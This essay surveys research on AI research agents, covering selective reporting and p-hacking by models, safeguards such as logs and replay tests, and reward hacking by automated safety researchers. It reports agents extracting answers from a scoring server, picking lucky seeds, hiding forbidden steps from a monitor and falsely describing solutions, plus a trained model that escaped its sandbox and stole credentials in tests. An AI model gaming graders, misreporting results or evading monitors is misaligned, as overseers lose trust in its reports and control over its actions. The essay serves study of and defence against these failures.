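The scientific papers that language models learn from have a similar problem. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at about 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The figure is rough, partly because a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false. But a model trained on such papers would overestimate how often ideas work.

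It could also propose ideas that other researchers have already tested and rejected. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the claim that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large study across many laboratories found little support for the claim, but an agent that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistent support. If agents then publish only their own successes, later models will learn from those too. Chauhan presents this loop as a risk, not a measured effect.

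### Agents that choose results after seeing them

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems that automate research from idea to paper. Each system runs several experiments and uses a language model to choose which one to develop or report. In machine learning, that choice should depend on training and validation data, because the test data are for a single final measurement.

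From each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked the same on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores alone, so the best experiment now had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times per project, with the original scores and again with the reversed ones:

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
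|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0% → 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores to choose. A developer can prevent this error by hiding the scores until the choice is final.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) studied much newer models in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated a trial of an employment program in which every true effect was zero, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 98% for GPT-6 Luna. On data from a real workplace wellness study, with the treatment labels shuffled so that no effect could exist, Luna reported a significant result in all 34 analyses.

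Yet when Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sonnet 5.5 data from a famous 1994 study of minimum wages and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", it refused, writing that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It recognized the study in about a fifth of its runs, but it behaved almost the same when the researchers disguised the data. This was the more explicit of the two requests, so a developer can't assume that a model that refuses open p-hacking will also avoid it when the request sounds innocent.

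Agents don't always favor positive results. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reviewers read the agents' code and raw model calls and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking.

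### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Selection can happen even when nobody asks for a striking result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyze data rigorously, but gave them personas with different beliefs. One question was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Twenty agents had a pro-immigration persona and twenty had an anti-immigration one. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

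The two personas tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. In the first round, the personas' results were nearly identical. The gap grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

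Most of the reports looked sound when read alone. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of 160, and a majority of human experts approved 31 of the 40 they read.

The effect of personas may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Luna still selected for significance, reporting a false finding in 98% of the simulated trials.

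### Log, plan, count and correct

The first safeguard is a complete log, because readers can rarely detect selective reporting from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw in AI-written research. Half of the cases contained the flaw, and the model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a later version of the study, in which these figures were 53.7% and 81.5%.

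The software that runs the experiments should write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it. The log should record every run, including crashes and abandoned ideas, and keep valid negative results separate from technical failures. A program can then compare the number of runs in the agent's report with the number in the log, and the developer can withhold the reward if the numbers differ.

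The agent should also fix its main test before it sees any results, by recording the hypothesis, the data, the outcome measure, the exclusions and the threshold. It can still explore afterwards, but it has to label those findings exploratory, since presenting them as the original hypothesis would be HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds to this list the exact model version, its settings, the full prompts and any pilot runs. Its template is for studies of AI agents as participants, but the same choices arise when a research agent uses a language model to label data.

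A registered plan doesn't help much if the agent could quietly try the experiment first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. The researcher settles the procedure on current models and registers it with rules for which future models qualify. The final analysis then runs on the first qualifying model to come out, so the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to that model before registering.

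Thomas and colleagues tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks with no true effect. Setups that produced a false effect on one model did not reproduce it on the next model in 73.9% of cases in one task and 72.7% in the other. In their registered test, six of seven such setups did not reproduce the false effect on the next model. About a quarter of the false effects still carried over, so retesting on another model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In ordinary experiments, fresh data can serve the same purpose as the new model.

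The next step is to count the tests and correct for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the chance of any false finding falls from 64% to just under 5%.

The developer also has to decide which tests to count together. Correcting for the 16 attempts at each question would still leave false findings on about 30 of the 625 questions, three times the number of true successes. Correcting for all 10,000 attempts would lower the threshold to 0.000005. A typical experiment would then need about 3.7 times as much data to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

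Repeating only the apparent successes on fresh data takes far less work, roughly 550 extra experiments. Of the 500 false findings, about 25 would pass a second test at the 5% level and about one would pass a third. The repeats would also reject some of the true findings.

The agent's own corrections are a poor substitute. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran it again on random parts of the data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently, but even a perfect log contains only the ones it ran. In the simulated trials, the agents often mentioned a correction, but none gave the corrected p-value as its main result.

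### Replay the agent to estimate selection

Gunsilius and colleagues get around this by using something that is impossible with a human researcher. They reset the agent and let it do the whole analysis again on different data:

1. The agent analyzes the full data and reports one analysis with a p-value $p$.
2. The developer draws many random subsets of the data and runs the code for that analysis on each.
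3. The developer sorts the subsets into favorable ones, where the p-value is at most $p$, and unfavorable ones.
4. A fresh copy of the agent starts from the original instructions on each of a number of subsets from both groups.
5. The developer records how often these copies choose the same analysis on favorable subsets ($a_1$) and on unfavorable ones ($a_0$).

The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

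If there is no real effect, a fraction $p$ of datasets give a p-value of $p$ or lower. The numerator is therefore the chance that the agent chooses this analysis and gets a p-value that low, and the denominator is the chance that it chooses this analysis. If the agent ignores the results, $a_1 = a_0$ and its p-value doesn't change.

On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6 Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. In about 3,000 replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favorable subsets and 7.2% of unfavorable ones. The formula corrects the p-value to 0.043, 1.72 times the original. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result is no longer significant under the cautious version of the test.

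The method guarantees that, when there is no real effect, the corrected p-value will be 0.05 or less in at most 5% of the cases where the agent chooses that analysis. This holds in the limit of large datasets and many replays, and only if the units in the data are independent and the instructions don't depend on the results. The agent must also describe its analysis accurately, choose in much the same way on small samples as on the full data, and pick the analysis often enough for it to recur in the replays. The method won't detect invented data or faulty code.

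In the simulated trials, the replay test cut Luna's false findings from 98.0% to 5.1% with 640 replays per analysis. In 19 of the 99 trials, though, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method couldn't estimate a corrected value and treated the result as not significant. The test also misses some real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test planned in advance.

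Compute is the main obstacle for the developer. Checking 500 findings with only 240 replays each would take 120,000 runs, twelve times as many as the original experiment. The method also corrects each analysis separately, so if none of the 625 questions had a real effect, about 31 would still yield a false finding. The method makes most sense for a few important results, and only where the data can be split into meaningful subsets.

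Miao and colleagues propose a different check, the m-value, which measures how extreme a result is among all the sound analyses that agents with various personas tried on the same data. It needs only one set of runs per question, which cost about $100 for the immigration data. But Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding a more extreme persona can change a result's m-value even when the evidence stays the same.

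### Experiments that could refute the claim

Correcting a p-value doesn't test whether the explanation behind it is right. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should focus on trying to refute their own claims. When an agent writes software, each failed test rules out a wrong program, but when it reanalyzes a fixed dataset, each new analysis tends to add another plausible explanation. Fa and Culjak told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a US health survey and another to find none, and both succeeded with defensible methods. They ran each goal only once, so the result is more an illustration than an experiment.

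By Fa and Culjak's standard, no result is complete without the best attempt to refute it. If an agent claims that a new optimizer trains networks faster, it should tune the old optimizer equally and check whether the new one is still faster. Researchers used to lack the time for serious attempts at refutation, but an agent that can produce hundreds of analyses can also produce these checks.

Fa and Culjak describe an existing system, POPPER, in which agents design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis. It turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It can then combine e-values from successive tests while controlling the rate of false findings. POPPER did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in far less time, but it only analyzes existing databases. Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments too, and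 to treat their claims as hypotheses until someone has run those experiments.

However, an agent rewarded for claims that survive testing has a reason to choose weak tests. The developer could have a separate agent design the tests and reward that agent for each claim it correctly refutes. The log should include these tests too. Otherwise, the first agent could keep only the ones its claim passed.

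### An archive of failed ideas

A complete log can also stop agents from repeating failures. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Graveyard Bench, which tests whether a model avoids research directions already shown to fail. The failures come from medical practices that later trials overturned, registered clinical trials that didn't support their hypotheses, and psychology findings that didn't replicate. The model proposes a research idea and gets a higher score for better avoiding these failed directions.

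An AI agent built the benchmark, once with a single sentence of human guidance and once with detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. These were the scores out of 100 for two models that took no part in building it:

| Model | One-sentence guidance | Detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 84.4 |
| Nemotron (30 billion parameters) | 75.4 | 52.0 |

Detailed guidance produced a harder benchmark, on which the smaller model lost about half the available points. But each version has only ten tasks, with one attempt at each, so a single task can move a score by up to ten points, and the 6.3-point difference for Opus may be chance. The model that wrote the tasks also graded the answers and judged the quality of the benchmark. From the versions that passed the quality checks, Li and colleagues kept the one on which that model scored lowest. Choosing the lowest of several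 noisy scores exaggerates how hard the benchmark is for that model, though less so for the two models in the table.

Unlike Graveyard Bench, *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) compares agents with and without access to an archive. After each failed attempt, a second agent reads the code and output and writes a short record of what the research agent tried, what happened, whether the fault lay in the code, the method or the hypothesis, how widely the failure applies, and what to try instead. Before the next experiment, the research agent has to accept or reject each record and give a reason.

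Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31.6% of a set of scientific coding tasks at first, and the same share when it simply tried again. It solved 36.8% when given one failure record per task, 44.7% when given the raw code and output from three rounds, and 47.4% when given a record that summarized three failed rounds. These percentages fit a set of 38 tasks. If there were 38, one record added two solved tasks, and the summary led to one more solved task than the raw output.

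The records also helped on new problems. Wang built an archive of 15 successes and 43 failures from simulations of several wave and fluid-flow systems, then gave agents three new questions about one of those systems. They solved none without the archive, one with only the successes, and all three with only the failures. Three questions are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but the failures plausibly helped more because they recorded where methods that worked on one system broke down on another. In a separate test on a system that the archive didn't cover, agents solved none of four tasks without the archive and two with it.

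An archive only helps if the agent uses it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions stated that training for 100 epochs caused overfitting and that it should not test this again. The agent tested it again at least six times, each time reasoning that the context was different. Wang's rule that the agent must respond to every record is one way to prevent this. The experiment system could also search the log before each run and ask the agent what has changed since the last failure.

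A developer could build a larger and more relevant version of Graveyard Bench from such a log. They would ask the agent to propose experiments on questions with known failures, with and without access to the records, and count how often it proposes a failed route. A model may have memorized the public failures in Graveyard Bench, but private records are unlikely to be in its training data.

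## Keep reward hacking in research from shaping the model

A complete log of an agent's experiments includes any cheating, so a developer who trains on the log may also train on the cheating. Some of the best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which has automated part of its safety research and described how the agents cheated.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

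The score was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by the weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. They progressed faster when each began with a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, much like the model that Si and colleagues trained to propose experiments.

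### How the agents cheated

The agents sent their predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned only a score. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds of reward hacking across the chat task and two others, which involved checking mathematics and code:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one. On the coding task, an agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which models' programs tended to be correct.
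- **Running the code.** Agents wrote tests for the programs they were supposed to judge and ran them, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- **Picking lucky runs.** In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.
- **Extracting the answers.** Agents changed one prediction, resubmitted, and saw whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

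The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and cheated anyway. Six submissions are enough to extract five answers.

Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main result because it was the hardest to hack. But the agents could query its test set without limit, so the 0.97 is the best of many scores on the same data and is probably too high. A better test moved two of the methods to the mathematics and coding tasks, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both tasks, but the other worked only on mathematics.

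The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences, but those preferences were too faint on the production data to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they only tried asking for a one-word choice between A and B.

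### Ten faults and one favorite technique

Anthropic published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

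The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers, though the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The 96% for reward hacking comes from a model with 2 billion parameters, so it is only weak evidence that a large research agent would stop tampering with its grader.

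The methods were much less varied than the faults. The agents mostly refined techniques already popular in the literature, and 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This kind of search can tune a known remedy very well, but it is poor evidence that agents can find a new one.

Chen and colleagues used stricter safeguards than the first study did. Each agent described its method in a short paper before training, and the system froze the paper so that the agent couldn't rewrite it to fit the result. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

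A monitor still found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%, and the researchers excluded those attempts. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the monitor that approved their code. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehavior in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

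### A false safety result

If an agent cheats on an ordinary benchmark, the developer slightly overestimates a model and will probably find out when people use it. A false safety result can do more damage because it affects which precautions the developer takes. A developer who wrongly believes a method removes deception may use it on the next model and relax some other safeguard. Because a model that deceives well looks honest, ordinary use may not expose the mistake.

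The weak-to-strong problem is an especially clear case because its purpose is to find ways of supervising models whose answers nobody can check. A method that secretly depends on running the code or extracting the answers works only when somebody can check the answers. It would fail on the models it was meant for, and nobody would be able to tell.

Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly for this reason. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people judge poorly, because people miss their errors. The web version of the report has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Even for these faults, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a research agent would go through next.

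### What cheating teaches a model

Wen and colleagues suggest training future automated researchers on the logs of earlier ones, including every dead end. These logs would be valuable data, but an undetected hack in one looks like a success. The model might learn the hack itself and also something more general about how to treat the people who set the task.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave models information about possible hacks, then used reinforcement learning to train them on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that could be passed by cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They cooperated with malicious users, pretended to accept their training while reasoning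 about harmful goals, and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment.

Anthropic later deliberately trained a much larger model to cheat. It used 80 production environments it knew to be hackable, to simulate a training run without its usual precautions. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a target it had described as real. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

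Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and Anthropic found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. Its misbehavior seems to have been a way to get high scores rather than a sign of general hostility. This also made the misbehavior hard to detect, because ordinary alignment tests contain few graders to cheat.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with models it did not train to cheat. In the summer of 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that its pre-release audits had not found signs of misalignment this severe. The company considers reward hacking in training a plausible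 cause but hasn't shown that it was the cause.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic's results suggest that rewarding a model for cheating can change its aims well beyond the original task. But the researchers chose environments that the models could hack, and in some experiments they also told the models how to hack them. The effect might be much weaker in ordinary training.

Attempts to reproduce it outside Anthropic have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to hack but became badly misaligned on only some of the tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without severe misalignment in models trained with reinforcement learning alone. In EleutherAI's *Investigating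 reward hacking*, Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks.

The evidence is also divided on whether models learn to aim to satisfy the grader. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. There are also signs that cheating is declining. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks.

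The outside experiments probably involved much less training than Hacker-Opus received, so they don't rule out the effect at larger scale. Hacker-Opus is the more realistic experiment, although Anthropic picked its environments for their faults. That objection is weaker for research agents, because when only one honest attempt in 1,000 succeeds, even an uncommon trick can supply most of the rewarded attempts without anyone planning it.

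### Give permission in the prompt

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from learning misconduct when it learns a hack. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompt that permits or requests the hack, and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instructions allowed the hack during training, the model should be less likely to become an assistant that defies instructions.

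It has worked in two somewhat different ways. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on programs that cheated their tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of MacDiarmid and colleagues, the models learned to cheat, but their misalignment did not spread to other situations.

The softmax rule offers a partial explanation. Training the model to imitate an answer to which it gives probability $\pi$ raises that answer's logit in proportion to $1-\pi$. If the hack is a single choice that the model would make 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when the prompt asks for it, training pushes the logit up by 0.99 units in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Training therefore changes the model much less when the prompt asks for the hack. This fits the finding that prompts which elicit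 a behavior more strongly tend to inoculate against it better. Anthropic warns that the correlation is noisy, which makes good prompts hard to choose in advance, and that training for more passes over the data sometimes weakens the protection.

Jose and Stastny tested the method in conditions that resemble a research agent's worst case. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and cheating was the way to get a reward. The prompt included hints about hacks, such as ending the program before any test ran. Models that learned these hacks became more misaligned. When the researchers added "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the prompt, the models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

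However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from inoculation prompting in the open models they trained.

### Beliefs that did not protect the model

A prompt protects a model only while the developer controls its training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

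The model seemed to accept this view. It stated it when asked, defended it in debates, and rated its own hacks more favorably. But under the same reinforcement learning, it learned reward hacking faster and ended up more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

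In another case, documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to hack also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being untrustworthy. So a developer can't tell what a model will learn from cheating by asking for the model's opinion of cheating.

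### Misalignment that returns in familiar settings

A model can also pass its safety tests because they look nothing like its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

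Training on good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code.

Inoculation left a similar weakness. Sentences that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even if they were harmless or meant the opposite. This happened less, but still happened, when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning. These experiments used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so the rates may not apply to a research agent.

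Scored research tasks are the setting that most resembles a research agent's training, and they are also where people will use it. Good behavior in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence that the agent will behave well in use. Hacker-Opus similarly misbehaved mainly when there was a grader. Developers should run safety tests inside realistic research tasks, with a visible grader and an opportunity to cheat. They should also try prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, including ones that forbid hacking.

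### Finding the hack in the transcript

A developer has to find a hack before removing it from the data. Li and colleagues, who also built Graveyard Bench, measured how well language models can find hacks, using HackBench, a collection of 169 research transcripts that contain reward hacking. In 41 of them, the agent cheated on its own. For the other 128, a language model inserted hacking commands into the transcript and changed the later outputs to match.

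One kind of hack edits the grader to keep only the best random seed instead of the average. Another adds the test set to the training data. In a task to make a language model run faster, the hack returned dummy text during the grader's speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which just one is a hack. The monitoring model has to name the exact commands. These are some of the results, where precision is the share of flagged commands that were hacks and recall is the share of hacks that the model flagged:

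| Monitoring model | Precision | Recall | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic used to monitor its automated researchers, missed nearly half. Anthropic's figure of 39 cheating attempts could therefore be too low. The comparison is loose, though, because noticing that an attempt contains cheating is easier than identifying every command involved. An inserted hack may also lack the reasoning that would reveal a real agent's cheating.

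HackBench doesn't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent, because every transcript in it contains a hack. With only ten true successes in 10,000 attempts, discarding even one because of a false alarm would lose a tenth of them, so a person should read every flagged success before discarding it.

Knowing exactly where a hack occurs could also help the developer keep some of the careful work around it. If one command out of 264 is a hack, the developer could stop the model from learning that command, but would also have to remove the steps that depended on it, including the final claim of success.

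### Drop, penalize, label or inoculate

Suppose that 100 of the 110 accepted attempts in the running example are hacks, and that a monitor catches 70 of them without flagging any honest success. The developer has four options:

| Choice | A hack the monitor catches | A hack the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Teaches the model nothing | Gets the full reward |
| Penalize it | Becomes less likely | Gets the full reward |
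| Label it | Becomes tied to the label | Looks like honest work |
| Inoculate | Counts as permitted | Counts as permitted |

Dropping the caught hacks is the obvious choice for a model that learns by imitation. It leaves 30 hacks and 10 true successes, which raises the share of true successes from 9% to 25%. In reinforcement learning, dropping them is not enough to discourage a recurring trick. A trick that gets past the monitor 30% of the time earns an average reward of 0.3, which is 300 times that of an honest attempt.

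A penalty can reverse this. With a reward of −1 for a caught hack, the same trick earns an average of −0.4, so the model should learn to avoid it. But the calculation assumes that the monitor misses hacks at random. If the monitor always catches crude hacks and misses subtle ones, the subtle ones still earn 1, and the penalty steers the model towards them.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that this is a basic problem with training against an imperfect monitor. The model can come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than evidence of what people want, and more training can make it better at evading the monitor. The argument is theoretical, but one of Golechha and colleagues' experiments points to a related danger. When they added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model still learned to hack, but it wrote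 reasoning that falsely described solving the problem. A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning would miss such hacks. Penalties are safest for hacks that software can detect every time, such as attempts to write to the grader's files.

One approach keeps the hacked attempts in the data and labels them with how they were scored. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training with a label for the kind of evaluation each example received. The aim is for the model to learn how behavior depends on the evaluation, so that a label for stricter evaluation brings out better behavior. So far this has been tested only in two small proof-of-concept experiments. Labels could also have side effects. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to hack can increase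 or decrease its hacking.

Inoculation is the only one of the four that doesn't require finding the hack, because the developer can add permission to cheat to every prompt in a suspect environment. Its main drawback is that an agent with this permission may start cheating sooner, as Jose and Stastny warn. An agent that succeeds honestly once in 1,000 attempts might then stop doing so.

Repairing the environment is better than any of these, because a hack that no longer works gets no reward. After its security incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior. For the hacks that remain, the developer can use different instructions for collecting attempts and for training on them. Li and colleagues found that their agents rarely hacked when the task explicitly forbade it, so the instructions for collecting attempts should forbid it. But if the agent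 cheats anyway and nobody notices, training on that attempt with the prohibition in the prompt would reward the model for breaking an explicit rule. So before training on attempts from an environment with suspected loopholes, the developer should replace the prohibition with permission to hack.
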